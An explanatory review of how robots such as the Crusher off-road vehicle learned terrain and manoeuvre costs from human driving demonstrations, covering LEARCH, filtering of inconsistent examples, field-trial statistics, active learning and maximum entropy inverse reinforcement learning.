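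In the overhead test, planned paths were scored against the routes people had actually drawn, without replanning those routes, so a wide corridor couldn't improve its score by making the test more lenient. But the benefit for recorded drives was small. All the losses in that test fell between 0.588 and 0.604, so choosing the best width instead of the worst could have lowered the loss by at most about 3 per cent. The losses on overhead maps varied far more, between 0.42 and 0.60, possibly because a line drawn on an image can easily be several cells off, while a driver has to steer around a tree with the real vehicle.

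Testing against held-out human paths can't detect errors that the drivers share. If every driver swings too wide around rocks, the held-out paths will too, and a cost function that copies this habit will score better than one that doesn't. The tests can show that a remedy removes accidental variation from the training data, but not that the resulting driving is better than the drivers' own.

Ratliff and colleagues suggest two refinements without testing them. A corridor could vary in width, so that the planner must follow the example closely at a narrow gap but only loosely in open country. An expert who considers two routes equally good could also supply both, and the planner could choose whichever corridor had the lower current cost.

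### Filtering moments that contradict the rest of a drive

A narrow corridor around the example path cannot correct the path at a cul-de-sac. In such cases, Silver and colleagues chose to find and discard the misleading time steps.

They measured how badly each time step fits by its slack. The slack is the gap that remains after training between the cost of the replanned example and the cost of the cheapest path on the altered map.

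Suppose a drive has 500 time steps. At 15 of them, the driver appears to turn from open grass into bushes for no reason, and at many of the others, the driver clearly prefers grass to bushes. If grass gives the same readings throughout the drive, and so do bushes, no cost function can satisfy both groups. Giving bushes a lower cost than grass would fit the 15 steps but create large gaps at the others. The algorithm minimises the total slack, so it leaves most of it at the 15 steps, where it is easy to notice.

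A large slack doesn't have to be the driver's fault, though. The cost function may simply be too limited to express a perfectly sensible preference. To separate the two explanations, Silver and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Take a single drive and learn a cost function from all its time steps, using more complex regressions than the final cost function will have.
2. Find the time steps whose slack is a statistical outlier compared with the rest of the drive, and remove them.
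3. Repeat this for every drive.
4. Learn the final cost function from the remaining time steps of all the drives, using the simpler regressions.

If even an overly flexible function can't fit a time step together with the others, the contradiction is probably in the example. But the flexibility needs a limit, because a function that could assign a special cost to every slightly unusual reading might also fit the faulty steps, which would then no longer stand out.

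Unless the unseen part of the route is replanned, the filter might also discard time steps because of a detour far beyond sensor range, even though the driving near the vehicle was a good example.

The procedure assumes that a driver plans fairly consistently within one drive. Silver and colleagues consider this assumption safe, because learning from that driver would be a flawed idea without it. They also expect filtering to remove little useful data, because they think a step that contradicts the rest of the drive is unlikely to illustrate anything important.

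#### The test on one drive

In their 2009 paper, Silver and colleagues tested the filter by learning two cost functions from the same drive, one with all the time steps and one after automatically removing about 10 per cent of them.

| | No filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.532 | 0.493 |
| Validation loss | 0.596 | 0.582 |

Both training losses cover only the 90 per cent of steps left after filtering, so the 7 per cent improvement didn't come from leaving the hardest steps out of the score. The removed steps had been distorting the costs, and without them the function fitted the rest of the drive better. Some improvement of this kind was to be expected. The more interesting result is that the validation loss fell by about 2 per cent on drives not used in training.

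A difference of 0.014 from one training drive is weak evidence, because another drive could have given a different result. Silver and colleagues also do not report the effect of removing 10 per cent of the steps at random, which would have shown whether the choice of steps mattered. The result does show that discarding a tenth of this drive did not lower the score on unseen driving.

The filter also can't deal with every kind of contradiction. It judges each drive on its own, so it won't detect a disagreement between drivers. Suppose one operator will cross a metre of bush to save 5 metres of grass, and another will drive 8 metres of grass to avoid it. Each can be perfectly consistent, and every one of their time steps may pass the filter. The final cost function then has to fit both, and where it ends up depends partly on which operator drove more. The same applies to someone who makes the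 same mistake all the way through a drive. (Later probabilistic methods treat variation in driving as part of the model instead of as an error to remove.)

The filter also depends on the faulty steps being a minority. If the driver spends most of a short drive avoiding a hazard that the robot's features don't show, the few ordinary steps may look inconsistent instead.

#### What if the driver was right?

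A time step can look inconsistent because the driver noticed something important that the robot couldn't represent. Suppose the driver steers sharply around an overgrown ditch that has the same terrain features as the meadows the driver crosses everywhere else. The few time steps before the ditch will have a large slack, so the filter will remove them, although they may be the most valuable part of the drive.

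Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered example may have been correct, but they argue that filtering is still better because the robot could not have learned what the example demonstrated with its current features and planner. This argument is convincing for the hidden ditch, because keeping the steps would only raise the cost of all meadows.

The argument is weaker for terrain that is merely rare. If a drive includes one patch of soft mud with distinctive readings, the robot's features are good enough to learn from it. An overly flexible cost function should be able to give mud its own cost, so the slack would be small and the filter would keep those steps. But the preliminary training must first find that cost. LEARCH gives more influence to readings with large differences in visitation counts, so a few cells of mud have little influence compared with hundreds of cells of grass.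 If the training stops early, the mud may still have a large slack, and the filter would discard steps that the robot could have learned from. The published test doesn't show how often this happens, because a mistake about terrain that almost never occurs would hardly change an average validation loss, even if that terrain could disable the vehicle.

Silver and colleagues also propose that an expert review the steps that were filtered out, which are few enough that this takes much less effort than checking all the demonstrations. The expert would look for what the robot was missing, such as a feature that reveals ditches or a planner that can make a tighter turn. After adding it, the team could train again on the same drives with the discarded steps included. Silver and colleagues say only that an expert may be able to do this, and they give no example of a missing capability that Crusher's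 engineers found this way.

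## Learned against hand-tuned costs in Crusher's field trials, 2009 to 2010

Silver and colleagues had tested balancing, corridors and filtering by checking how closely planned paths matched the routes people drew or drove. To find out whether the learned onboard costs also made Crusher drive well, they had to run them on the vehicle. They compared the learned costs with the engineered cost function that Crusher already used, which had been developed over more than three years.

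### The engineered cost function

According to Silver and colleagues, the team's version control logs, which record every change programmers commit, contain 145 changes to the structure of the model that turned terrain features into costs and more than 300 changes to its parameters. Over three years, that comes to about three changes a week. Engineers also had to test settings that they later abandoned, either on recorded data or on the vehicle, but the logs leave those out.

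Much of this work was maintenance. Silver and colleagues' 2009 paper describes how students, staff and faculty kept retuning the function when Crusher met new kinds of terrain, while trying to preserve its performance on terrain it already handled well. These aims can conflict. For example, a higher cost for low, dense objects may keep Crusher off tree stumps at a new site but make it swerve around harmless clumps of grass at an old one.

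All this tuning had produced a strong system, but in the timed trial of prior maps, the expert spent only 20 minutes setting the class costs. Beating the expert's result was therefore a much easier test than matching the onboard function.

### Four cost functions on one vehicle

The team compared the engineered function with three functions learned from the safety operators' drives. They learned the first with Field D\* alone and the second with Crusher's local planner. They learned the third with the local planner too, after replacing the driver's path at each time step with a plan that this planner could choose. The table lists the three functions as Field D\* costs, local-planner costs and replanned costs.

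Crusher made 295 runs from one waypoint to the next with each function, covering more than 150 kilometres in all. An asterisk marks a difference from the engineered function that Silver and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Average per run | Engineered costs | Field D\* costs | Local-planner costs | Replanned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed (m/s) | 3.24 | 3.34\* | 3.28 | 3.39\* |
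| Commanded turning rate (degrees/s) | 6.56 | 4.96\* | 5.93\* | 5.08\* |
| Direction switches per metre | 0.107 | 0.081\* | 0.100 | 0.082\* |
| Motor current (A) | 7.53 | 7.11\* | 7.35 | 7.02\* |
| Largest suspension movement (m) | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.234\* |
| Vertical acceleration (m/s²) | 0.696 | 0.710\* | 0.699 | 0.706\* |
| Safety stops | 0.027 | 0.054\* | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Safety stops in 295 runs (calculated) | 8 | 16 | 10 | 9 |

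The last row multiplies the stop rate by 295. In the 2009 paper, Silver and colleagues report 8 stops where the rate is 0.027 and 10 where it is 0.034, which confirms that the rates are per run.

With the Field D\* costs, Crusher drove faster, turned less and backed up less than with the engineered costs, but had twice as many safety stops. Silver and colleagues call this behaviour overly aggressive. With the local-planner costs, Crusher drove much as it did with the engineered costs, and the only significant differences were slightly less turning and sideways movement.

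The replanned costs gave the best results of the three. Commanded speed was 5 per cent higher than with the engineered costs, the turning rate was 23 per cent lower and the motors drew 7 per cent less current, while the number of stops was almost the same. Silver and colleagues count the lower current and the smaller suspension movement as reduced wear on the vehicle. Vertical acceleration rose by 1 per cent, which was also significant, but they don't discuss it. Crusher may have bounced a little more because it was going faster.

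In the trial of Crusher's onboard costs, the best learned function roughly matched the engineered one on safety and did slightly better on speed and some measures of wear. This result is more modest than the superior autonomous performance Silver claims for the learned methods in his thesis, where he is summarising work on several vehicles and in simulation.

### Why the Field D\* costs were too low

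The Field D\* costs had risen only until Field D\* avoided each obstacle, and the local planner often needed a longer detour to avoid the same obstacle.

Raising the cost of every obstacle by one factor wouldn't have fixed this, because the shortfall differs from one obstacle to the next. In this made-up case, grass costs 1 per metre:

| Obstacle | Extra grass with Field D\* | Extra grass with the local planner | Necessary increase in the obstacle's added cost |
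|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock | 1 m | 6 m | 6 times |
| Wide thicket | 20 m | 25 m | 1.25 times |

If engineers raised both added costs sixfold, Crusher would avoid the rock but would also take a detour of up to 120 metres to stay out of the thicket. The right correction depends on the shape of each obstacle and on the manoeuvres available, so the team had to repeat the learning with the local planner.

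An offline test that planned with Field D\* would not have revealed that the costs were too low for the vehicle, because they could still score well against held-out drives.

The local-planner costs corrected the bias but still contained noise, and Silver and colleagues credit the replanning step with removing some of it. Crusher then had fewer patches of harmless ground with falsely high costs to swerve around, but still avoided real obstacles. In 2009, Silver and colleagues had similarly suggested that Crusher turned harder with the engineered function because that function might produce more false alarms than the learned one.

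### How much the stop counts can show

The claim of equal safety rests on 9 stops against 8, so few that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. If the stops were independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the true stop rate with the replanned costs runs from less than half the engineered rate to nearly three times it. A very large loss of safety is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a doubling of the stop rate.

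The result for the Field D\* costs is also less certain than it looks. If they had been as safe as the engineered costs, at least 16 of the 24 stops would still have occurred with them about 8 per cent of the time. Silver and colleagues mark the difference as significant but do not name the test or the threshold. They say they compared the functions waypoint by waypoint, and if they paired runs over the same ground, they could have detected smaller differences than is possible with this simple calculation.

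The evidence that Crusher's driving style changed is stronger. Silver and colleagues compared each of the three learned functions with the engineered one on 12 measures and marked 22 of the 36 differences as significant. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two.

But a change in driving style can be good or bad. The Field D\* costs and the replanned costs led to nearly identical speeds, turning rates and numbers of direction switches, yet Silver and colleagues interpret these figures as excessive aggression with the Field D\* costs and as efficiency with the replanned costs. The two differed in the number of stops, 16 with the Field D\* costs and 9 with the replanned costs, but two equally safe cost functions would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. Their interpretation is still plausible, because there was good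 reason to expect the Field D\* costs to be too low.

The similarity is also consistent with another explanation of how replanning helped. The team chose the new example paths using a cost function learned with Field D\*, so the replanned costs may have kept some of that function's tendency to send Crusher over things rather than around them. Crusher would then have turned less partly for that reason, and not only because there was less noise. The published averages can't separate the two effects.

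The gain in speed is also uncertain, because the 2009 and 2010 papers disagree on whether it is significant. The learned function in the 2009 paper has the same average speed, turning rate and roll as the replanned costs in the 2010 paper, but 10 stops instead of 9. In 2009, Silver and colleagues gave the difference in speed a p-value of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 15 per cent of the time. In 2010, they marked the difference between the same two averages as significant. The 2009 analysis treated every run as an independent trial, so a switch to paired runs might explain the change, but neither paper mentions the discrepancy. The reduction in turning is more certain, because it was significant in both papers.

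Safety stops also depend on the supervisor's judgement. Crusher's safety operators had supplied the demonstrations, and if they also supervised the trials, they may have been quicker to stop a vehicle that didn't drive as they would, which would have favoured the learned functions. The papers don't report whether the supervisors knew which cost function was running. A stop that prevented a serious accident also counts the same as one ordered out of caution.

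### Why the trial had no single score

In the field trials of prior maps, the team had scored each run by the costs that Crusher's onboard function assigned to the ground the robot crossed. This time the team was testing the onboard function itself. The planner seeks out ground that its function rates as low-cost, so scoring every run with any one function would have favoured the runs that used it.

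Silver and colleagues therefore recorded separate statistics and compared them one by one. They explain that combining them into one number would have required a "manually tuned and essentially arbitrary weighting", the problem they had set out to avoid by learning from demonstrations.

The programme's goal, which Bagnell and colleagues describe as safe travel in the least possible time, combines safety and travel time. The comparison below, of the learned functions with the engineered one over 295 runs, illustrates how much the weighting of the two matters. It assumes that Crusher always drove at its commanded speed and that the average distances in the 2010 paper (between 124 and 131 metres per run) are the distances it covered.

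| Cost function | Driving time saved | Extra safety stops |
|---|---|---|
| Field D\* costs | 16 min | 8 |
| Local-planner costs | 8 min | 2 |
| Replanned costs | 18 min | 1 |

If a safety stop is as bad as losing one minute, all three learned functions beat the engineered one. If a stop is as bad as losing five minutes, only the replanned costs do. Above about 18 minutes, the engineered function beats all three. The replanned costs saved the most time with the fewest extra stops, so they beat the other two learned functions at any weight. Whether they also beat the engineered function depends on how many minutes a stop counts for, and that would depend on whether the stop prevented minor damage or the loss of the vehicle. A full comparison would also need weights for wear, energy use and rough handling.

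Validation loss would have given a single number without weights of this kind, but it would have favoured the learned functions, as with the prior maps. It would also have penalised an engineered function for driving better than the operators. For the onboard costs, Silver and colleagues report validation losses only for different versions of LEARCH.

### The saving in labour

The learned and hand-tuned costs differed much more in the human effort they required than in how the robot drove. Silver and colleagues estimated that engineering the hand-tuned cost function took "easily hundreds of hours", while collecting the demonstrations took a few hours. They inferred the first figure from the number of logged changes and the work each one required. It seems reasonable, since 445 changes at half an hour each would take more than 220 hours. Even if the engineering had taken only 60 hours, three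 hours of demonstration would be a twentieth of that.

This comparison leaves out the research that produced LEARCH, which took several years and included the field trials of the Field D\* costs. Inventing the method for a single vehicle would have saved nothing, but it does save work for teams that can reuse it, including the original team whenever it changes its perception software and relearns the costs from the recorded drives.

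The learned functions also benefited from work done during the years of hand-tuning. They used terrain features that Crusher's engineers had designed, and the engineers presumably improved some of those features after seeing the hand-tuned vehicle make mistakes. With a few hours of demonstration, engineers no longer had to set costs by hand, but they still had to decide what the robot should measure.

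### Whether the learned costs are the driver's own

Ratliff and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about whether the demonstrator is really trying to minimise any cost, and they do not claim that the learned cost function records what the drivers wanted. A cost function can make the robot's planner behave like the driver even if the driver chooses routes in a completely different way.

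The field trial supports this caution. The team learned three cost functions from the operators' drives, and Crusher drove differently with each. The operators' preferences were the same whichever planner the team later used for training, so at most one of these functions could have described those preferences correctly.

The failure of the Field D\* costs points the same way. If they had captured how much extra distance the operators thought a rock was worth avoiding, a planner with fewer manoeuvres should still have made reasonable choices with them. It would have taken the longer detour whenever the operators would have considered it worthwhile. Instead, the costs had risen only as far as Field D\* required. (This argument isn't conclusive, because the local planner chose one manoeuvre at a time and might have driven badly even with the right costs.)

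Later theorists studied inverse reinforcement learning as a way to recover a person's real preferences. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined the most common models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). One assumes that the person always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the person makes mistakes, but that worse mistakes are less likely. Skalse and Abate worked out mathematically how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the method draws false conclusions about the person's reward function. In a 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they concluded that even a very mild departure can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

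These results apply only partly to Crusher. Skalse and Abate count an inference as successful if it gets the person's reward function approximately right, while LEARCH succeeds if the planner reproduces the person's routes. The guarantee on how far planned paths can stray from the examples doesn't depend on why the driver chose those routes, so wrong assumptions about the driver can't invalidate it. The theory also shows only that large errors in the inferred reward are possible, not that any particular set of drives will produce them.

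But the guarantee covers only the training maps. On new ground, the learned costs have to predict what the driver would have done there, and they may fail if the driver's choices don't follow from terrain costs. Held-out drives can test this on similar terrain. The field trial tested it more broadly, at least for one vehicle and its planner.

The theory becomes fully relevant when someone treats the costs as the driver's preferences and uses them for a different purpose. Suppose the operators kept two metres away from rocks because they found it hard to judge distances by remote control. If the terrain features showed which cells were near rocks, LEARCH could learn a high cost for that ground, and Crusher would keep the same distance, which would be successful imitation. If engineers then installed the same cost function on a narrower vehicle with accurate range sensors, the vehicle might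 make a long detour to avoid a gap between two rocks, even though it could easily fit through and the operators would have been happy for it to do so.

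## Choosing which demonstrations to request, and learning manoeuvre preferences, 2010 to 2012

Crusher's operators didn't have to assign terrain costs by hand, but someone still had to decide where they should drive. The costs learned from their drives also covered only the ground, so the operators couldn't teach the planner their preference for gentle turns over sharp ones. Silver worked on both problems in his 2010 thesis, and he, Bagnell and Stentz published a paper on each in 2012.

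### Why experts may pick the wrong examples

In 2010, Silver and colleagues complained that hand-tuning never really ends. Learning from demonstrations makes each correction quicker, but the team still doesn't know what to demonstrate until the robot makes a mistake, which may be expensive with a six-tonne vehicle.

A well-chosen set of demonstrations would prevent some of these mistakes. *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) describes choosing the best demonstrations as a burden that these methods still place on the expert. The choice is hard because the program represents terrain as a list of feature values, and two meadows that look alike to a person may give quite different laser readings. The expert also can't tell which terrain costs the existing examples have already determined. In the group's early tests on prior maps,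 LEARCH learned less from each additional route than from the one before, so an expert could easily spend an hour drawing routes that barely change the cost map.

Silver and colleagues used active learning, in which the learning program selects the examples it will learn from. Their two approaches ask the expert for specific demonstrations that should provide useful information about something that is either novel to the current system or uncertain. The made-up examples below illustrate novelty and uncertainty in general, not the paper's particular algorithms.

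### Novel ground

Novelty depends only on terrain features. Suppose each cell has two features, object height and vegetation density, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The training paths crossed grass at (0.1, 0.2) and bushes at (0.4, 0.7). A new cell at (0.1, 0.25) is only 0.05 away from the grass, so its cost is probably about right. A stand of thin saplings at (0.8, 0.1) is about 0.7 away from both, so the cost function still assigns it a cost, but without support from any driver's choice.

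The comparison must use only the cells that paths crossed in training, because LEARCH gets no data about the rest of the training maps. A novelty test that counted the whole map as familiar would fail to flag a pond as novel if it appeared on the map but no path had crossed it.

Once the program has found the saplings, it must request a route that makes the expert choose between crossing them and going around. If the route passes 200 metres to one side, the expert will draw a line across the meadow and reveal nothing about saplings, so the start and goal have to lie on opposite sides of the stand. The program learns about the saplings' cost even if the expert avoids them, which is useful when the unfamiliar ground may be dangerous. For example, if the direct line crosses 10 metres of saplings and the expert instead goes around over 40 metres of grass, saplings must cost more than four times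 as much per metre as grass.

### Uncertain costs

A cost can be uncertain even on ground that appears in every drive. In the earlier example with grass and bushes, two drawn paths left the cost of bush anywhere between three and six times that of grass. More routes through the same kinds of terrain may or may not narrow that range. It depends on how much grass the driver has to cross to avoid the bushes:

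| Extra grass needed to avoid 2 cells of bush | Best route if bush costs 3 times as much | Best route if bush costs 6 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | Around | Around |
| 9 cells | Through | Around |
| 20 cells | Through | Through |

Only the middle case is worth requesting a demonstration for. If the expert goes around, the ratio is between 4.5 and 6, and if the expert goes through, it is between 3 and 4.5. Either answer halves the range, and four such requests would reduce its width from 3 to about 0.2. In each of the other two cases, all the remaining cost functions already give the same route, although someone choosing routes by eye could find these cases just as sensible to request.

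With dozens of features, no one can write down the range of acceptable costs like this. A common substitute in machine learning is to train several models on different parts of the data and look for cases where their predictions differ. For a robot, the comparison should be between planned routes. Ten cost functions may assign a swamp ten very different costs, but if all of them are high enough that the planner avoids it, a demonstration there won't change how the robot drives on that map.

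The most informative requests offer two routes of nearly equal cost, but human experts choose least consistently between such routes. An expert with almost no preference may choose differently on different days, and the program would then rule out half the range because of an arbitrary choice.

Uncertainty and novelty tests also detect different problems. A pond is flat and has no vegetation, so several cost functions learned on dry ground might all wrongly give it a low cost. An uncertainty test would then miss the pond because the functions agree, but a novelty test could flag it if its colour or laser returns were unusual. Bushes can be familiar and still have an uncertain cost if no driver has ever faced a close choice about them. Neither test would detect an overgrown ditch whose features match those of a meadow.

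### What the requests achieved

In their experiments, Silver and colleagues found that these approaches improved generalisation and reduced the expert's interaction with the system. Achieving both is a stronger result than achieving either alone, because more demonstrations usually improve generalisation anyway and an expert can always save time by giving fewer. The individual requests must therefore have been more informative. The time saved in practice also depends on where the expert has to give the demonstration. For a prior map, the expert draws another line on the image, but for onboard costs, the expert may have to take the vehicle to the other end of the site.

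*Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) describes a common scheme for actively requesting demonstrations, in which the program rates each situation as the robot acts, hands control to an expert when novelty or uncertainty passes a threshold, and takes it back when the situation returns to normal. The paper describes this as time-consuming, since the expert has to stand by, and proposes asking for whole episodes instead. A route drawn from start to goal is already a whole episode in this sense.

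*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) criticises several earlier methods because someone has to tune the threshold by hand. If it is too low, the robot will ask for help at every unusual shrub, and if it is too high, the robot will drive into unfamiliar terrain without asking. Still, the engineer has to choose only one threshold instead of dozens of terrain costs. A program that ranks the possible requests and submits only the top ten needs no threshold, but someone must still choose how many to submit.

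Novelty and uncertainty also don't measure how much a mistake would matter. Suppose a program is unsure whether dry grass should cost 1 or 1.5 times as much as green grass, and also whether a rare dark patch is shadow or a hole. A mistake about the grass may slightly affect thousands of routes, while a mistake about the patch could end a drive. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) say they know of no earlier strategy that directly minimised the risk of the learned behaviour performing badly. Their algorithm uses bounds on that performance to decide where to ask. This seems closer to what an off-road vehicle team needs, although someone still has to supply features that distinguish the hole from the shadow.

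### Costs for how the vehicle moves

A terrain cost depends only on where the vehicle goes. The total cost of a 50-metre path is the same whether Crusher drives it forwards or backwards, smoothly or in jerks. In the Crusher trial, learned terrain costs changed how often the vehicle turned and reversed, but only because they changed which ground it tried to avoid.

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, extended learning from demonstration to driving styles and preferences between manoeuvres. For preferences of this kind, the cost has to depend on the vehicle's state (its position, heading and speed, for example) and on the action it takes there. A simple way to write the cost of a path *P* is

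*K*(*P*) = sum over the steps of *P* of [ *C*(terrain features) + *M*(manoeuvre features) ]

where *C* is the terrain cost and *M* an additional cost for the motion. The manoeuvre features could include how sharply the vehicle turns, how suddenly the steering changes, and whether it is reversing.

Suppose a driver goes around a tree in a wide, gentle curve over 44 metres of grass. The planner finds a route of 41 metres that goes nearly straight to the tree and then turns hard for 6 metres. Both routes are all grass, so with terrain costs alone the driver's route is an unachievable example. Now let grass cost 1 per metre and add a cost *h* for each metre of hard turning. The driver's route is the better one if

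44 < 41 + 6*h*

so any *h* above 0.5 will do. Learning can find such a value in the same way as a terrain cost. The planned path contains 6 metres of hard turning and the example path none, so the correction raises the cost of hard turning. With a step size of 0.1, *h* goes from 0 to 0.6 in one round, and the planner then chooses the gentle curve.

Balanced weighting treated excess length, such as the driver's extra 3 metres, as an imperfection, but some of it may therefore have been a reasonable preference that the cost function couldn't express. However, an algorithm that learns driving style can also pick up sloppiness. If a driver swings wide from inattention, the algorithm may raise the cost of hard turning just as it would for someone who values a smooth ride. Only consistency across many turns gives it some chance of telling the two apart.

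The two kinds of cost have to be on the same scale, as Crusher's prior and onboard costs did. If an engineer multiplied all the terrain costs by ten and left *h* at 0.6, the routes would cost 440 and 413.6, and the planner would choose the hard turn again.

Adding separate costs for speed and turning isn't always enough, either. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the sideways acceleration is 0.4 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s and 6.4 m/s² at 8 m/s. A driver may be happy to go fast and happy to turn sharply but unwilling to do both at once. The cost function then needs a feature that combines them, such as the sideways acceleration itself. (Work from 2026 makes the cost of the terrain depend on speed as well.)

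### Fitting a driver's style to the planner's manoeuvres

When the team replaced drivers' paths with plans that Crusher's local planner could choose, it ignored how smoothly the driver had steered. The same substitution would remove much of the information needed to learn driving style, so the replacement has to resemble the driver's motion as well as cross suitable ground.

Which of the planner's paths best matches the driver's can depend on how the paths are measured. Suppose the driver follows a curve with a radius of 27 metres, and the planner offers only 20 or 40. The 20-metre curve is closer in radius. But steering is often measured by curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius. The driver's curvature is 0.037, and the planner's options are 0.050 and 0.025, so the 40-metre curve is slightly closer. The program therefore learns from a sharper turn than the driver made if it compares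 radii, and from a gentler one if it compares curvatures.

Silver and colleagues compared learned driving styles with hand-tuned ones in simulation and on a real autonomous vehicle. They found that learning gave better autonomous performance with less expert interaction. This result is more favourable to learning than that of the Crusher trial of onboard costs, but the tasks differ. "Better" is also hard to define for a driving style, because competent drivers can disagree about whether to accept a rougher ride to arrive sooner.

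Differences between operators were a nuisance for Crusher because the team wanted one terrain cost function. In road driving, however, a passenger may want the car to match their own driving style. *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, from 2016, uses inverse reinforcement learning to extract each person's pattern of swerving. It reports that the planner could approximate a good variety of the demonstrations, although they contain random variation. A person won't steer identically around the same obstacle twice, so even a cost function learned from one driver has to average over some differences.

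### What the expert still has to foresee

When the program requests demonstrations, the expert no longer has to guess which parts of the available data it handles poorly. But the program can request demonstrations only on ground it has data about. This matters little for a prior map, because imagery of the whole site exists before the drive and the program can search every cell. For onboard perception, the program has only what the vehicle's sensors have recorded. If all the recordings come from summer, it can't request a demonstration on snow. Someone still has to foresee that the robot will meet snow and record some, even if the program can then pick the most useful routes.

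The expert must also know the right answer, but ground that is new to the robot may be new to the expert too, particularly when the request concerns a patch of strange colour in an aerial image. A mistake is more serious here than in an ordinary demonstration. Dozens of other routes across grass will outweigh an expert's misjudgement of one meadow, but a single requested route past an unfamiliar marsh may be the program's only evidence about marshes. Filtering out inconsistent examples wouldn't help, because no other example would contradict the mistaken one. A second request on the same kind of ground, preferably to a different expert, would provide a check, but it would use some of the time that active learning was meant to save.

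## Neural networks and probabilistic models of the driver, 2016 to 2026

Two sensible drivers will often take different routes past the same bushes, and so will one driver on different days. LEARCH treats this variation as error because it compares each example path with the planner's single best path. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey introduced in 2008, includes this variation in its model of the driver. Since 2016, researchers have used the method to train neural networks that compute terrain costs.

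### A driver who usually takes the cheaper path

The method assumes that a driver might take any path, but that a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. If *K*(*P*) is the total cost of path *P*, its probability is

*p*(*P*) = exp(−*K*(*P*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−*K*) over all paths between the same two points, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal costs are equally likely, and a path that costs 1 more than another is 2.7 times less likely. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole routes, so Skalse and Abate's warnings about wrong models of the driver apply here too.

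The learning program looks for costs that make the example paths as probable as possible. For one example path *E*,

log *p*(*E*) = −*K*(*E*) − log *Z*

A small increase in the cost of grass lowers the first term in proportion to the example path's visitation count for grass. It raises the second term in proportion to the expected visitation count, which is the average over all paths weighted by their probabilities. The slope is therefore the expected count minus the example path's count. If the expected count is higher than the driver's, the cost of grass should go up. LEARCH uses the same difference, but with the count from one planned path instead of the average.

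| | LEARCH | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the driver | None | Cheaper paths are exponentially more likely |
| Alternative to the example path | The cheapest path after subtracting the loss | All paths, weighted by probability |
| Margin | Set by the loss | None |
| Corrections end when | The planned path matches the example | Expected and demonstrated counts are equal |
| Overall scale of the costs | Doesn't affect the best path | Reflects how consistently drivers choose cheap paths |

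In the earlier example, the driver crossed 10 cells of grass to avoid a shortcut through 4 of grass and 2 of bush. If these are the only two paths and every cell costs 1, the maximum entropy model gives the shortcut a probability of 98 per cent. The corrections are −5.9 for grass and +2.0 for bush, almost the same as LEARCH's −6 and +2, but the methods differ later in training. Once the shortcut costs 3 more than the driver's path, LEARCH has stopped, because it requires a margin of only 0.3. The maximum entropy corrections have shrunk to −0.3 and +0.1, but they continue because the model still gives the shortcut, which the driver didn't take, a probability of 5 per cent. With a single example path, training would widen the cost gap for ever, so something else has to end it.

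The probabilistic model is more useful when drives disagree. If eight of ten drives past these bushes go around them and two go through, maximum entropy training gives the route around a probability of 80 per cent by making its cost 1.39 lower. With a six-to-four split, the difference would be 0.41. Maximum margin training would make the difference 0.3 in both cases, because satisfying the majority with the full margin always reduces the average slack. The maximum entropy costs therefore reflect how one-sided the drivers' choices were. But they can't distinguish one inconsistent driver from two consistent drivers with different standards, since both can produce the same ten routes.

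Needlessly long routes also distort the learned costs less, as long as some drivers take the short one. Suppose two routes cross 10 and 12 cells of identical grass, and three of ten drivers take the longer one. The learned cost settles at 0.42 per cell, where the model predicts this same split. If all ten drivers take the longer route, the cost of grass keeps falling, as it does in LEARCH without balanced weighting.

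The program can't list every path to compute the expected counts. It uses a softened version of the grid planner's equation instead:

*g*(*s*) = −log of the sum over neighbours *s′* of exp(−[*c*(*s*, *s′*) + *g*(*s′*)])

The result is close to the ordinary minimum when one neighbour offers a route to the goal at much lower cost than the others, but when two are equally good, both count. The program repeats this calculation across the map, then passes probability from cell to cell, starting at the vehicle's position, to find how often the modelled driver visits each one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, ran 150 rounds of the first calculation and 120 of the second for every training example.

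### What changes when a network learns the features

LEARCH fits a new regression in each round and multiplies the old costs by the result. A neural network has one fixed set of parameters, *θ*, which the program adjusts repeatedly:

change in *θ* ∝ sum over cells *x* of [expected visits to *x* − driver's visits to *x*] × [slope of *C*(*x*) with respect to *θ*]

The first bracket is the same difference in visits as before. The second is how much each parameter affects the cost of that cell, which standard neural-network software computes automatically. The network takes no longer to run after a thousand rounds than after one, so it avoids the speed problem that limited LEARCH to linear functions and a few small trees.

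Most of these networks are fully convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position on the map, so a cell's cost can depend on its surroundings. LEARCH needed blurred copies of the features for this, but a convolutional network can compute its own if its filters cover a wide enough area.

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied the approach to cost maps for city driving. A summary of Wulfmeier's doctoral work, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning*, describes the data as 120 kilometres of driving with laser scans, collected over a year from 13 drivers and divided into 25,000 example paths. The learned costs were better than hand-made ones at identifying traversable paths and predicting where people drove. They were also robust to sensor calibration errors.

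The planning step used only the sensor data available at the start of each example path, which Wulfmeier acknowledges as a limitation. Dynamic LEARCH had dealt with the same problem in 2009 by building a new map for every time step. Cells that neither the drivers nor the modelled driver visit also contribute nothing to the correction. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* that Wulfmeier and colleagues noticed their networks did worse on terrain rarely encountered in training.

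### Opposite costs for the same pits

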